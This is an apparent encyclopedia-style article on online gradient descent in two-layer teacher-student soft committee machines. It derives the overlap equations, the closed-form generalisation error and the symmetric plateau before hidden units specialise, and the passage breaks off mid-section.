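# Hidden-unit specialisation in two-layer teacher-student networks

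## What is a teacher-student network, and what does it mean for a hidden unit to specialise?

In a teacher-student model, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are fixed. The teacher labels a stream of random inputs, and a learning rule adjusts the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to these labels. Statistical physicists took up the model because it let them calculate the course of training, which others could only simulate. They found that in networks with one layer of hidden units, the units between input and output, all the student's hidden units first learn the same rough average of the task. The error then stops falling for a long time, and only later does each hidden unit come to match a particular hidden unit of the teacher. Physicists call this last step specialisation.

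The teacher is a fixed formula, and the student's task is to recover the weights in that formula from examples of its inputs and outputs. Endres and Riegler (1999), in *Learning dynamics on different timescales*, present the names "teacher" and "student" as a metaphor.

### The model

An input is a list of N numbers, written ξ, each drawn independently with mean zero and variance one. Hidden unit i of the student has N weights, which form a vector J_i. The unit multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the products to get its activation, x_i = J_i · ξ. It then applies an activation function g to x_i. Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* uses g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For positive x, g(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within x of zero, so g(1) is about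 0.68 and g(2) about 0.95. The output is nearly proportional to the activation when the activation is small, and levels off near −1 or 1 when it is large.

The student's output is the plain sum over its K hidden units:

σ = g(x_1) + g(x_2) + … + g(x_K)

Each hidden unit enters this sum with a fixed weight of one, and training changes only the first-layer weight vectors J_i. Such a network is called a soft committee machine. In the older committee machine, each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 and the majority determines the network's output. The soft version uses the smooth function g, so its hidden units output graded values instead. The teacher has the same architecture, with M hidden units, weight vectors B_n and activations y_n = B_n · ξ, and its output ζ = g(y_1) + … + g(y_M) is the label.

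On a single example, the student's error is half the squared difference between the two outputs, ½(σ − ζ)². The generalisation error is the average of this error over all possible inputs, which is the expected error on a new input. Because the distribution of inputs is known here, we can calculate the generalisation error with a formula instead of estimating it on a test set, as we would have to with real data.

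Training proceeds by online gradient descent. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and "online" means that each step uses one fresh example and then discards it. For the soft committee machine the step is

J_i → J_i + (η/N) δ_i ξ, with δ_i = g′(x_i)(ζ − σ),

where η is the learning rate. The factor (ζ − σ), the amount by which the student's output fell short, is common to all the hidden units, and so is the input ξ. Only g′(x_i), the slope of the activation function at the unit's current activation, differs from one to the next. Two hidden units that start with identical weights therefore receive identical corrections for ever. And because a single step moves the weights so little, the student needs a number of examples proportional to N to get anywhere, which is why the natural clock is the training time α = μ/N, the number of examples μ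 divided by the input dimension.

### Overlaps as lengths and angles

A student with three hidden units and a thousand inputs has 3,000 weights, and hardly any of them means much alone. The relative positions of the weight vectors matter, and inner products measure them. The overlap R_in = J_i · B_n compares a student vector with a teacher vector, Q_ik = J_i · J_k compares two student vectors, and T_nm = B_n · B_m compares two teacher vectors. An inner product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so Q_ii is the squared length of J_i, and an overlap of zero means the two vectors are at right angles.

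The overlap R_in equals the average of x_i y_n over inputs, so a large R_in means that the activations of student unit i and teacher unit n rise and fall together. T is fixed by the task, while R and Q change during training. For K = M = 3, R has nine entries and Q has six distinct ones. These fifteen numbers determine the generalisation error and, when N is very large, obey a closed set of differential equations.

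Saad and Solla mostly took teacher vectors of length one at right angles to each other, which makes T the identity matrix. The geometry is then easy to picture. The teacher vectors serve as coordinate axes, and row i of R lists the coordinates of J_i along them. Anything left over is a component perpendicular to every teacher vector, J_i^⊥, and Pythagoras gives

Q_ii = R_i1² + R_i2² + … + R_iM² + |J_i^⊥|².

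Specialisation is complete when R_in = 1 and Q_ii = 1, because every other term on the right must then vanish, making J_i an exact copy of B_n.

Without specialisation, a student can't distinguish some inputs to which the teacher gives different outputs. For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two hidden units, and both student vectors point halfway between B_1 and B_2. The student then responds only to the sum y_1 + y_2, so it gives the same output for an input with teacher activations (3, 0) as for one with (1.5, 1.5). The teacher's outputs are about 1.00 and 1.73. Changing the lengths of the student's vectors doesn't help, because its output still depends only on the sum. Once J_1 has turned towards B_1 and J_2 towards B_2, the student can give the two inputs different outputs.

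### Relabelling the hidden units

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If J_1 and J_2 change places, the student's output stays the same for every input, and so does its error. This is permutation symmetry, and it means that a perfect student is never unique: with three hidden units there are six equivalent versions, with K there are K!. The student has learned the teacher perfectly when R is a permutation of the identity, with a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Which permutation makes no difference. (Trainable output weights would add another symmetry. Since erf is an odd function, reversing the sign of J_i together with the sign of its output weight would change nothing. Output weights held at +1 rule this out.)

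The error as a function of the weights has permutation symmetry throughout training, but the student's own state may not. When all the entries of R are equal, relabelling the hidden units does not change R. When the student has specialised, relabelling turns R into a different matrix. Physicists say the symmetry breaks when training leaves a state that relabelling does not change and moves towards one of the K! equally good states that relabelling exchanges.

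### A run with three hidden units

The standard illustration has K = M = 3 and η = 0.1. Saad and Solla showed it in more than one paper, most simply in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. They obtained the curves by integrating the differential equations for the overlaps, not by training a network. These equations hold in the limit of infinite N, so only the starting values are random. Saad and Solla drew the squared lengths Q_ii at random between 0 and 0.5 and all the other student overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹².

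The error drops fast at first, as the three student vectors turn towards the space spanned by the teacher vectors and all nine entries of R rise together to a common value of about 0.26. The error then stalls at roughly 0.02 on what is now known as the symmetric plateau, where each student unit is equally similar to each teacher unit. This state is unstable, and tiny differences among the starting values of R grow throughout the plateau until one entry in each row rises towards 1 and the other two fall towards 0. As they do, the error begins to fall again. The student vectors stay correlated with one another a little longer before they move apart. In the end R is a permutation of the identity, Q equals T, and the error decays exponentially to zero.

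Two random vectors in N dimensions typically have a cosine of order 1/√N, which is about 0.03 for a thousand inputs. Starting overlaps as small as 10⁻¹² would correspond to some 10²⁴ inputs. Smaller initial differences take longer to grow, so the plateau in the published curves is longer than a network of ordinary size would show. The sequence of events does not depend on that choice of starting values. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained actual students with 784 inputs on a teacher with four hidden units, and single training runs closely followed the curves from the differential equations. For the student with four hidden units, they also showed that R was nearly uniform on the plateau and later had one dominant entry for each student unit.

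A student can learn its teacher perfectly only if it has at least as many hidden units (K) as the teacher (M). Saad and Solla call the task realisable when K = M, over-realisable when K is above M, and unrealisable when K is below M. Learning an unrealisable task goes through much the same stages, but the error settles above zero because some teacher units have no student unit to match them.

### The papers of 1995

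Physicists have studied networks that learn from a teacher since the 1980s. According to the review chapter *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), this literature dealt chiefly with a network's error after training. Early results on the training process were mostly confined to the online setting, where each example is used only once. A new example is statistically independent of the current weights, so it is easy to average over. Reusing examples destroys that independence and requires the much more complicated equations of dynamical mean-field theory.

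Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, derived deterministic differential equations for the order parameters, the few quantities, such as R and Q, that determine the error. They first studied a single-layer network, where the error decays exponentially if the learning rate is below a critical value. They then studied small networks with a hidden layer and fixed output weights: the committee machine, which adds the outputs of its hidden units, and the parity machine, which multiplies them. Here they found additional effects, which they attributed to the symmetries of these architectures. In the same year, Peter Riegler and Michael Biehl extended the calculation to networks that trained the output weights along with the first layer.

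Saad and Solla removed the restriction on size. They worked out the necessary averages in closed form for the erf activation function, which gave equations for any K and any M that are easy to solve by computer even when both are large. In *Recent preprints*, Solla lists the two main publications, both from 1995: the letter *Exact Solution for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* and the longer *On-Line Learning in Soft Committee Machines*. Saad and Solla credited Biehl and Schwarze with the online scenario and the soft committee machine. Goldt and colleagues attribute the equations to Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler together, which seems fairest. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) still start from this approach to study networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

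### Why a known teacher, and what the model leaves out

Goldt and colleagues point out that traditional theories of generalisation ignore the data and seek worst-case bounds. A teacher with random inputs defines the data completely, so one can calculate how a typical student behaves. A student with K > M has K − M more hidden units than its task requires. Goldt and colleagues find this a cleaner measure of overparameterisation than the common comparison of parameters with training examples, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) defines overparameterisation in the same way. Studying specialisation requires a known teacher. A network trained on photographs has no known set of correct hidden units to compare its own with, so the matrix R cannot be defined.

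Saad and Solla offered a further reason. Two-layer networks with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function, so a teacher with arbitrary M can represent a task of arbitrary complexity. This argument does not quite fit their own model. West and Saad (1998), in *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks*, note that soft committee machines have this property provided that the hidden units have adjustable biases, constants that shift each activation up or down. The 1995 model has no biases and uses erf as the activation function, so reversing the sign of the input always reverses the sign of the output. No such network, whatever its size, can approximate a function as simple as the squared length of the input.

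West and Saad considered the lack of biases a more severe restriction than the fixed output weights, and their own runs support this. With K = M = 2, the student without biases spent most of its training on the plateau, but when its biases were adjustable and the teacher had biases of only ±0.1, the symmetry broke almost at once. Training the output weights has mattered less so far, because the first-layer weights usually dominate the dynamics. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still fix the output weights and leave trainable ones and deeper networks to later work. Adding layers to the teacher and student is harder than training the output weights, and Gabrié and colleagues call it a major challenge for the whole approach.

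The assumption that each training example is used only once seems more realistic now than it did in the 1990s, when data were scarce and people trained on the same examples repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues observe that it is still only an approximation for image classification but is close to current practice for large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or twice.

In real data such as images, the pixels are correlated, whereas the model's inputs are independent, and the labels don't come from a two-layer network with a convenient activation function. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, moved closer to this situation by giving the student and teacher different activation functions. Their teacher used ReLU, which passes positive activations unchanged and sets negative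 ones to zero. Students with a similarly shaped activation function learned it with a small error, while the error of a student with erf levelled off at a higher value, although it had as many hidden units as the teacher.

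## How do thousands of weights reduce to a few equations?

The student's error on an input ξ depends on ξ only through the activations x_1, …, x_K and y_1, …, y_M. These K + M numbers also determine δ_i, which sets the size and sign of each correction. An individual weight therefore matters only through its effect on the distribution of the activations over random inputs. When N is large, the overlaps Q, R and T fully describe this distribution, so Saad and Solla could replace the update rule for the weights with a set of equations for the overlaps alone.

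### One training step

Online gradient descent changes the student's vectors by J_i → J_i + (η/N) δ_i ξ. The teacher's vectors stay where they are, so taking the inner product of both sides with B_n gives the change in R_in at once:

R_in → R_in + (η/N) δ_i y_n.

Suppose the student's output was too low on this example, which makes δ_i positive. Then R_in grows if y_n was positive and shrinks if y_n was negative.

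Q_ik is the product of two vectors that both change, so multiplying out gives more terms:

Q_ik → Q_ik + (η/N)(δ_i x_k + δ_k x_i) + (η²/N²) δ_i δ_k |ξ|².

The two terms linear in η come from the change in one vector multiplied by the old value of the other. The last term is the product of the two changes. It has a prefactor of 1/N², where the others have 1/N, but it also contains |ξ|², which is close to N because it is the sum of N squared inputs that each average one. With a thousand Gaussian inputs, |ξ|² typically differs from 1,000 by about 45. One factor of N therefore cancels, and the last term becomes (η²/N) δ_i δ_k, which scales with N in the same way as the others. R_in has no such term because B_n is fixed.

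The η² term survives even though the steps shrink as N goes to infinity. Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, point out that this is not just a limit of small steps, because the number of weights grows as the steps shrink. Each weight moves by an amount of order 1/N, but the movements are all aligned with ξ. Together they change the student's activation on that same example by (η/N) δ_i |ξ|², or about ηδ_i, which does not shrink with N.

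Dividing the learning rate by N is therefore a modelling choice that affects the limiting equations. Much smaller steps would remove the η² term, and much larger ones would make it dominate the linear terms.

Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) call the linear terms "learning" and the quadratic term "variance" in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*. They show that gradient flow, a smooth descent on the generalisation error averaged over all possible inputs, would produce only the linear terms. A real step follows the gradient for one example, which differs from the average gradient, and the quadratic term measures the effect of this difference. If each step averaged the gradients of b fresh examples, the quadratic term would shrink by a factor of b, because the inputs of different examples are nearly at right angles and their cross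 terms drop out.

The quadratic term is also never negative, because δ_i δ_k = g′(x_i) g′(x_k)(ζ − σ)² and the slope of erf is positive everywhere. It can therefore only increase Q_ik, and for i = k it lengthens the student's vectors. The equation for R has no matching term, so the extra length lies entirely in J_i^⊥, the component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors, where it contributes nothing to learning the task.

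### Why the activations are jointly Gaussian

The changes in R and Q still depend on the particular example. Averaging over examples requires the joint distribution of the K + M activations.

The activation x_i = J_i1 ξ_1 + … + J_iN ξ_N is a sum of N independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it has a normal distribution when N is large. Any linear combination of activations, such as 2x_1 − y_3, is also a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is normal too. By definition, this makes the activations jointly Gaussian. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* therefore treats them all as one random vector with K + M entries.

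Its mean is zero because the inputs have mean zero. The covariances follow from a short calculation:

⟨x_i x_k⟩ = Σ_r Σ_s J_ir J_ks ⟨ξ_r ξ_s⟩ = Σ_r J_ir J_kr = J_i · J_k = Q_ik.

Angle brackets denote the average over inputs. The double sum collapses because ⟨ξ_r ξ_s⟩ is one when r = s and zero otherwise. In the same way ⟨x_i y_n⟩ = R_in and ⟨y_n y_m⟩ = T_nm, so the covariance matrix of all the activations consists of four blocks:

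C = [ Q  R ; Rᵀ  T ],

with Q and R in the upper row, and the transpose of R and T in the lower one.

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariances. The average of any function of the activations therefore depends only on Q, R and T. Two students with different weights but the same overlaps have the same generalisation error, and on average one more example changes their overlaps by the same amount.

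This argument relies on assumptions about the inputs. Saad and Solla require only uncorrelated components with zero mean and unit variance. In *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020) draw the components from a normal distribution, which makes the activations exactly Gaussian for any N. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the weights have to be spread over many components. *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* gives the condition that all components of the weight vector are of the same order. A teacher vector B_1 = (1, 0, …, 0) violates this condition. With inputs of ±1, its activation y_1 equals ξ_1 and takes only two values, however large N is.

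If the inputs were correlated, the activations might still be Gaussian, but Q, R and T would no longer be enough to predict their own future values. With an input covariance matrix A other than the identity, the covariance of x_i and x_k would be J_iᵀ A J_k. Its change in one training step would involve J_iᵀ A² J_k, whose own change would involve J_iᵀ A³ J_k, and so on.

Goldt and colleagues tested inputs that violate the assumptions by replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, while a teacher network still supplied the labels. For students of various sizes, the final errors agreed well with those for Gaussian inputs. This is encouraging, but the equations predict how the overlaps change throughout training, and similar final errors do not show that the overlaps changed in the same way.

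The central limit theorem also requires the weights to be independent of the new input, so each example must be fresh. If the student has already trained on ξ once, its vector J_i contains the term (η/N) δ_i ξ from that step, which adds about ηδ_i to the activation when ξ is presented again. This contribution is about as large as the activation itself and depends nonlinearly on the earlier error, so the sum is no longer Gaussian. In *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) studied training sets whose size is proportional to N, where such repetitions are common and the activations become non-Gaussian.

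### From random steps to smooth curves

If the current values of the overlaps R and Q are known, averaging over the latest example gives their expected change. But the current values are also random, because they depend on every earlier example. According to Reents and Urbanczik, physicists usually argue that the overlaps are self-averaging, meaning that for large N practically every run from the same starting values follows the same course.

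A rough count makes this plausible. While α increases by one, the student sees N examples, and each changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/N. The average parts of these changes add up to a total of order one. The random parts have varying signs and partly cancel, as in a random walk, so their total is only of order √N × 1/N = 1/√N. This is about 0.03 for a thousand inputs and 0.001 for a million.

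Reents and Urbanczik gave conditions under which the argument is rigorous, and constructed an example in which self-averaging fails. In their example, the student is a perceptron, which has no hidden layer. Its weights all start at zero, and on average half of the training inputs are the teacher's own weight vector. If the first input is that vector, the student learns the task perfectly in one step and never changes again; otherwise it learns gradually. No single curve describes both kinds of run, even for infinite N.

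Where self-averaging holds, R and Q can stand for their own averages. Each example advances the training time α by 1/N, so dividing the average change by 1/N and letting N go to infinity gives the derivatives:

dR_in/dα = η ⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η ⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η² ⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

These are the equations of motion as Saad and Solla state them, with δ_i containing the teacher's output minus the student's. Goldt and colleagues define the error as student minus teacher, so their weight update has a minus sign. The compact form of their equations for R and Q lacks this sign, but their expanded form has the correct signs.

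R has KM entries and Q, being symmetric, has K(K + 1)/2 distinct ones. For K = M = 3 this makes nine equations for R and six for Q, whether the network has a thousand inputs or a million. For K = M = 100 there are 15,050 equations, a large number but one that stays fixed as N grows. The derivation assumes that K and M stay finite because, if the number of hidden units grew in proportion to N, the number of overlaps would grow like N², as fast as the number of weights. Replacing the weights with overlaps would then not make the problem much smaller.

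Most of this procedure also applies to models other than soft committee machines. Straat and colleagues follow the same steps for learning vector quantisation, a classification method that stores a typical example of each class and moves it a little with every new data point.

### The generalisation error in closed form

So far, the activation function has only had to be one for which the averages exist. Solving the equations requires evaluating these averages, which can be done by hand for Saad and Solla's choice, g(x) = erf(x/√2). Straat and colleagues note that this function closely resembles the more popular tanh but is easier to treat analytically.

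The generalisation error needs averages of the form ⟨g(u) g(v)⟩, where u and v are any two activations. A small trick gives the answer. Add to u a standard normal random number s, independent of everything else, and keep only the sign of the result. Averaged over s, sign(u + s) equals g(u). The product g(u) g(v) therefore has the same average as sign(u + s) sign(v + t), with a second independent random number t. The sums u + s and v + t are Gaussian with variances 1 + C_11 and 1 + C_22, where C is now the covariance matrix of u and v, and their covariance is still C_12. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the average product of the signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ, a classical result. Hence

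⟨g(u) g(v)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin [ C_12 / √((1 + C_11)(1 + C_22)) ].

Multiplying out the square in ε_g = ½⟨(σ − ζ)²⟩ and applying this to every pair of units gives Saad and Solla's formula:

ε_g = (1/π) { Σ_ik arcsin [ Q_ik / √((1 + Q_ii)(1 + Q_kk)) ]
 + Σ_nm arcsin [ T_nm / √((1 + T_nn)(1 + T_mm)) ]
 − 2 Σ_in arcsin [ R_in / √((1 + Q_ii)(1 + T_nn)) ] }.

The first sum depends only on the student, the second only on the teacher, and the third, which contains R, on both. If all the student's weights are zero, the first and third sums vanish. A teacher with M perpendicular vectors of length one contributes arcsin(1/2) = π/6 for each unit, and the error is M/6. For three units this is 0.5. The student in the standard example reaches its plateau at an error of about 0.02, which is some 96 per cent lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

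### The averages in the equations of motion

Writing out δ_i in the equation for R produces averages of three factors, for which Saad and Solla use the symbol I3 = ⟨g′(u) v g(w)⟩. Here u is always an activation of the student, while v and w can belong to either network. With the letters i, j, k, l for student units and n, m for teacher units, I3(i, n, m) stands for ⟨g′(x_i) y_n g(y_m)⟩, and

dR_in/dα = η { Σ_m I3(i, n, m) − Σ_j I3(i, n, j) }.

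The first sum is the contribution of the teacher's output and the second that of the student's. In closed form,

I3 = (2/π) · [ C_23 (1 + C_11) − C_12 C_13 ] / [ (1 + C_11) √Λ_3 ], with Λ_3 = (1 + C_11)(1 + C_33) − C_13²,

where C is the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of u, v and w. For I3(i, n, j), for example, C_11 = Q_ii, C_12 = R_in, C_13 = Q_ij, C_23 = R_jn and C_33 = Q_jj.

The formula is less mysterious than it looks. The slope g′(u) = √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) has the shape of a Gaussian itself. Multiplying the Gaussian distribution of the activations by it gives, up to a constant factor, another Gaussian distribution, in which values of u near zero have more weight and each covariance C_ab becomes

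C̃_ab = C_ab − C_a1 C_1b / (1 + C_11).

Examples count for more when the activation of unit i is small, because its output then still responds to changes in its weights. The remaining factor is the average of v g(w) under this reweighted distribution. Integration by parts turns it into C̃_23 times the average slope g′(w), and collecting the factors gives I3.

The linear terms in the equation for Q use the same function, with a student activation in the middle position. The quadratic term needs an average of four factors, I4 = ⟨g′(u) g′(v) g(w) g(z)⟩, so that altogether

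dQ_ik/dα = η { Σ_m I3(i, k, m) − Σ_j I3(i, k, j) } + η { Σ_m I3(k, i, m) − Σ_j I3(k, i, j) }
 + η² { Σ_nm I4(i, k, n, m) − 2 Σ_jn I4(i, k, j, n) + Σ_jl I4(i, k, j, l) }.

I4 combines the two calculations above. The two slopes reshape the Gaussian distribution as in I3, and the average of g(w) g(z) under the reshaped distribution is an arcsine, as in the generalisation error. The result is

I4 = (4/π²) · (1/√Λ_4) · arcsin [ Λ_0 / √(Λ_1 Λ_2) ], with Λ_4 = (1 + C_11)(1 + C_22) − C_12².

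Saad and Solla give Λ_0, Λ_1 and Λ_2 as polynomials in the entries of the 4 × 4 covariance matrix. Λ_0/Λ_4 is the covariance of w and z after the reshaping, and Λ_1/Λ_4 and Λ_2/Λ_4 are one plus their variances. The I4 terms in the equation for Q add up to the average squared output error, with each example weighted by the slopes of units i and k.

For K = M = 3, the fifteen equations written out this way contain 126 averages of type I3 and 162 of type I4, though many are equal by symmetry. A computer evaluates them almost instantly and uses no random numbers after the starting values are set.

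### A single hidden unit in numbers

With K = M = 1 and a teacher vector of length one, only two quantities change during training: the squared length Q of the student's vector and its overlap R with the teacher's. The general formulas reduce to

ε_g = (1/π) { arcsin [Q/(1 + Q)] + π/6 − 2 arcsin [R/√(2(1 + Q))] }

dR/dα = (2η/π) · 1/(1 + Q) · { (1 + Q − R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q) }

dQ/dα = (4η/π) · 1/(1 + Q) · { R/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − Q/√(1 + 2Q) }
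 + (4η²/π²) · 1/√(1 + 2Q) · { arcsin [(1 + 2Q − 2R²)/(2(1 + 2Q − R²))] + arcsin [Q/(1 + 3Q)] − 2 arcsin [R/√(2(1 + 3Q)(1 + 2Q − R²))] }.

Goldt and colleagues print the same pair of differential equations, with an extra term in dQ/dα for noise on the labels.

Take a student whose vector has length one and is perpendicular to the teacher's, so that Q = 1 and R = 0. Its error is 1/3. Inserting these values gives

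dR/dα = η/π ≈ 0.318η and dQ/dα ≈ −0.368η + 0.182η².

With η = 1 and a thousand inputs, one example changes R by +0.000318 and Q by −0.000186 on average, but a single example can have a quite different effect. For instance, an example that produces the activations x = 1 and y = 0.5 gives outputs of 0.683 for the student and 0.383 for the teacher. The student's output is too high, so δ = 0.484 × (0.383 − 0.683) ≈ −0.145, and the step lowers R by about 0.00007, away from the teacher. Q falls by about 0.00027. The equations describe the net effect of many such steps, which partly cancel one another.

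A hundred examples advance α by 0.1. Treating the derivatives as constant over this short time gives R ≈ 0.032 and Q ≈ 0.981, so the error falls from 0.333 to 0.321. The growth of R accounts for about six-sevenths of the initial fall. The shortening of the student's vector also helps a little, because a smaller output adds less error while the vector points in an unrelated direction.

The quadratic term in dQ/dα grows faster with the learning rate than the linear term does. At η = 0.1 it offsets about 5 per cent of the linear term, and at η = 1 about half. Above η ≈ 2.02 it is the larger of the two, so the student's vector initially gets longer, even though gradient descent on the generalisation error would shorten it.

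When R = Q = 1, the student matches the teacher and both derivatives are zero. The quadratic term also vanishes, because the student makes no error on any example and its weights are not updated. Learning starts without delay, since dR/dα is already positive at R = 0 and a single hidden unit has no permutation symmetry to break.

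## Why do all the hidden units first learn the same thing?

A network with several hidden units starts learning without delay, as a network with one does, but its hidden units all turn towards the sum of the teacher vectors. They settle near the symmetric fixed point, where every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit and the average correction to every weight is zero.

### The common pull

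When the standard run with K = M = 3 begins, the student vectors are practically perpendicular to the teacher vectors and to one another. The equation for R then reduces to

dR_in/dα = (η/π) √(2/(1 + Q_ii)).

The right-hand side does not contain the teacher index n, so each student unit gains overlap with all three teacher units at the same rate. Its vector therefore grows along B_1 + B_2 + B_3. The rate varies a little from one student unit to another, and lies between 0.37η and 0.45η for the starting lengths of the standard run.

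The hidden units first learn the same thing because the label is a sum over the teacher units. It is equally correlated with each teacher activation (⟨ζ y_n⟩ = 1/√π ≈ 0.56), and an example doesn't show how much each teacher unit contributed. Only the slope g′(x_i) differs between student units, and as long as x_i is equally correlated with y_1, y_2 and y_3, the slope can't favour one of them on average. West (1997), in *The Role of Biases in Neural Network Models*, inferred from the long symmetric phase that the hidden units' slopes hardly differ during it for a typical input.

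The growth stops because the student also adds up its hidden units' outputs. When three units all point in the direction of the sum of the teacher vectors, their combined output soon reaches about the right size, although each unit's vector is still less than half as long as a teacher vector.

### Deriving the fixed point

At small η, the term in η² drops out of the equations of motion, and the overlaps follow gradient flow on the generalisation error. A state where they stand still is then a stationary point of the error. To find the symmetric one, let all K student vectors be identical and point along the teacher sum:

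J_i = R (B_1 + B_2 + … + B_M).

The teacher vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so every entry of Q, on and off the diagonal, equals MR². Saad and Solla write C for the off-diagonal entries, and here C = Q. Putting R = √(Q/M) into the formula for the generalisation error leaves a function of one variable:

ε_g(Q) = (1/π) { K² arcsin [Q/(1 + Q)] + Mπ/6 − 2KM arcsin √(Q/(2M(1 + Q))) }.

Its derivative is

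dε_g/dQ = K/(π(1 + Q)) · { K/√(1 + 2Q) − M/√(Q(2M + (2M − 1)Q)) }.

For small Q the second term in the braces is the larger one, so longer student vectors lower the error. For large Q they raise it. The two terms balance when

K² Q (2M + (2M − 1)Q) = M² (1 + 2Q).

With K = M this equation factorises into

((2K − 1)Q − 1)(Q + 1) = 0.

A squared length cannot be −1, which leaves

Q* = C* = 1/(2K − 1) and R* = √(Q*/K) = 1/√(K(2K − 1)).

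For general K and M, the positive root of the quadratic is the formula that Saad and Solla published in 1995:

Q* = C* = (M/K²) · (M − K² + √(K⁴ − K² + M²))/(2M − 1), with R* = √(Q*/M).

The derivation assumed that the student vectors lie entirely within the space spanned by the teacher vectors. The equations of motion imply this without the assumption. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, wrote them down for a state with all entries of R equal and all entries of Q equal. For K = M, setting both derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

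(1 + Q − KR²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) = KR/√(1 + 2Q) and R/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) = Q/√(1 + 2Q).

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives Q(1 + Q) = KR²(1 + Q), so Q = KR². This means the student vectors have no component perpendicular to the teacher vectors.

The teacher vectors form the edges of a cube, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and all the student vectors point along its diagonal. The cosine of the angle between a student vector and each teacher vector is R*/√Q* = 1/√K. For three units, the angle is about 55 degrees and each student vector has length √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

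### The best guess from the sum alone

We can also derive these values in a second way that explains why training stalls there. When all the student's vectors point along the diagonal, its output depends on the input only through the sum of the teacher activations, S = y_1 + … + y_K. The best prediction from S is the average label over all inputs with that value of S.

This average is easy to work out. Given S, each y_n is normally distributed with mean S/K and variance 1 − 1/K. Averaging g over a normal variable with mean m and variance v gives g(m/√(1 + v)), by the same trick with the sign function that produced the error formula. The average label is therefore

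K g(S/√(K(2K − 1))) = K g(R*S),

which is exactly the output of the student at the symmetric fixed point. No function of S, however complicated, predicts the label better.

For K = 2, the symmetric student outputs 1.56 for both of the inputs compared earlier, which have teacher activations (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) and labels 1.00 and 1.73. This output is too high for the first input and too low for the second. The student's errors average to zero over all inputs with S = 3, as they do for every other value of S. Because the teacher units are also interchangeable, the average correction to a student vector is zero in every direction, even though the student makes an error on almost every example.

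In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) proved a closely related result for a student with one hidden unit and a trainable output weight, and a teacher with k perpendicular vectors of length one. At every stationary point where the student's vector and output weight are both nonzero, the student's vector lies along the sum of the teacher vectors. For erf, the best squared length is 1/(2k − 1) and the best output weight is k. K identical units with output weight one are equivalent to a single unit with output weight K, so this is the symmetric fixed point. Their loss is twice the plateau error because they define it without the factor ½. The result about the direction also holds for tanh, softplus and ReLU.

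The best single unit for imitating a teacher with M units has an output weight of M. K identical student units with weight one have a total output weight of K, which is wrong when K and M differ. With two student units and three teacher units, the fixed point is at Q* = 0.537 and R* = 0.423, and the error is 0.0235, compared with 0.0203 when the student also has three units. Richert and colleagues removed the mismatch by scaling the student's output with √M/K and the teacher's with 1/√M. The fixed point then has Q* = 1/(2M − 1), and neither this value nor the height of the plateau depends on K.

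### The height of the plateau

For K = M, both the student-student and the student-teacher arcsines in the error formula have the argument 1/(2K) at the fixed point. They combine to give the plateau error

ε_g* = (K/π) { π/6 − K arcsin [1/(2K)] }.

| K = M | Q* = C* | R* | Plateau error | Share of the error of a network that always outputs zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | 3.5% |
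| 3 | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.149 | 0.0362 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | 4.5% |

The plateau error grows with K mainly because the teacher's output also grows. As a share of that output, shown in the last column, the error hardly changes and tends to 1 − 3/π, or 4.5 per cent. If the outputs are normalised as Richert and colleagues propose, the plateau error rises towards 1/6 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.0075 for very wide teachers.

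When K is large, the student vectors on the plateau are so short that every unit operates in the nearly linear middle part of its activation function. The student's output is then close to S/√π, the best linear approximation to the teacher. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the teacher's hidden units, which accounts for only a few per cent of the output's variance because erf is not strongly curved for typical activations. A student can therefore have a small error on the plateau without having identified any of the teacher's units.

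Zhou and colleagues find a similar order of learning in networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to N. The student learns the linear and quadratic components of the teacher's function before any of its units specialise. For an odd function such as erf, the quadratic component is zero, so only the linear component remains.

### A minimum in some directions and a saddle overall

Within the symmetric subspace, where all entries of R are equal, no student with K = M has a lower error than the one at the fixed point. Adding components perpendicular to the teacher's vectors would not reduce the error, because these components respond to parts of the input that are independent of the label. The student's only information about the label would still be S, and the output at the fixed point is already the best function of S.

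Training returns to the fixed point quickly after a disturbance that all the units share. West linearised the small-η equations around the fixed point and found two negative eigenvalues. Converted to the output scaling used here, they are

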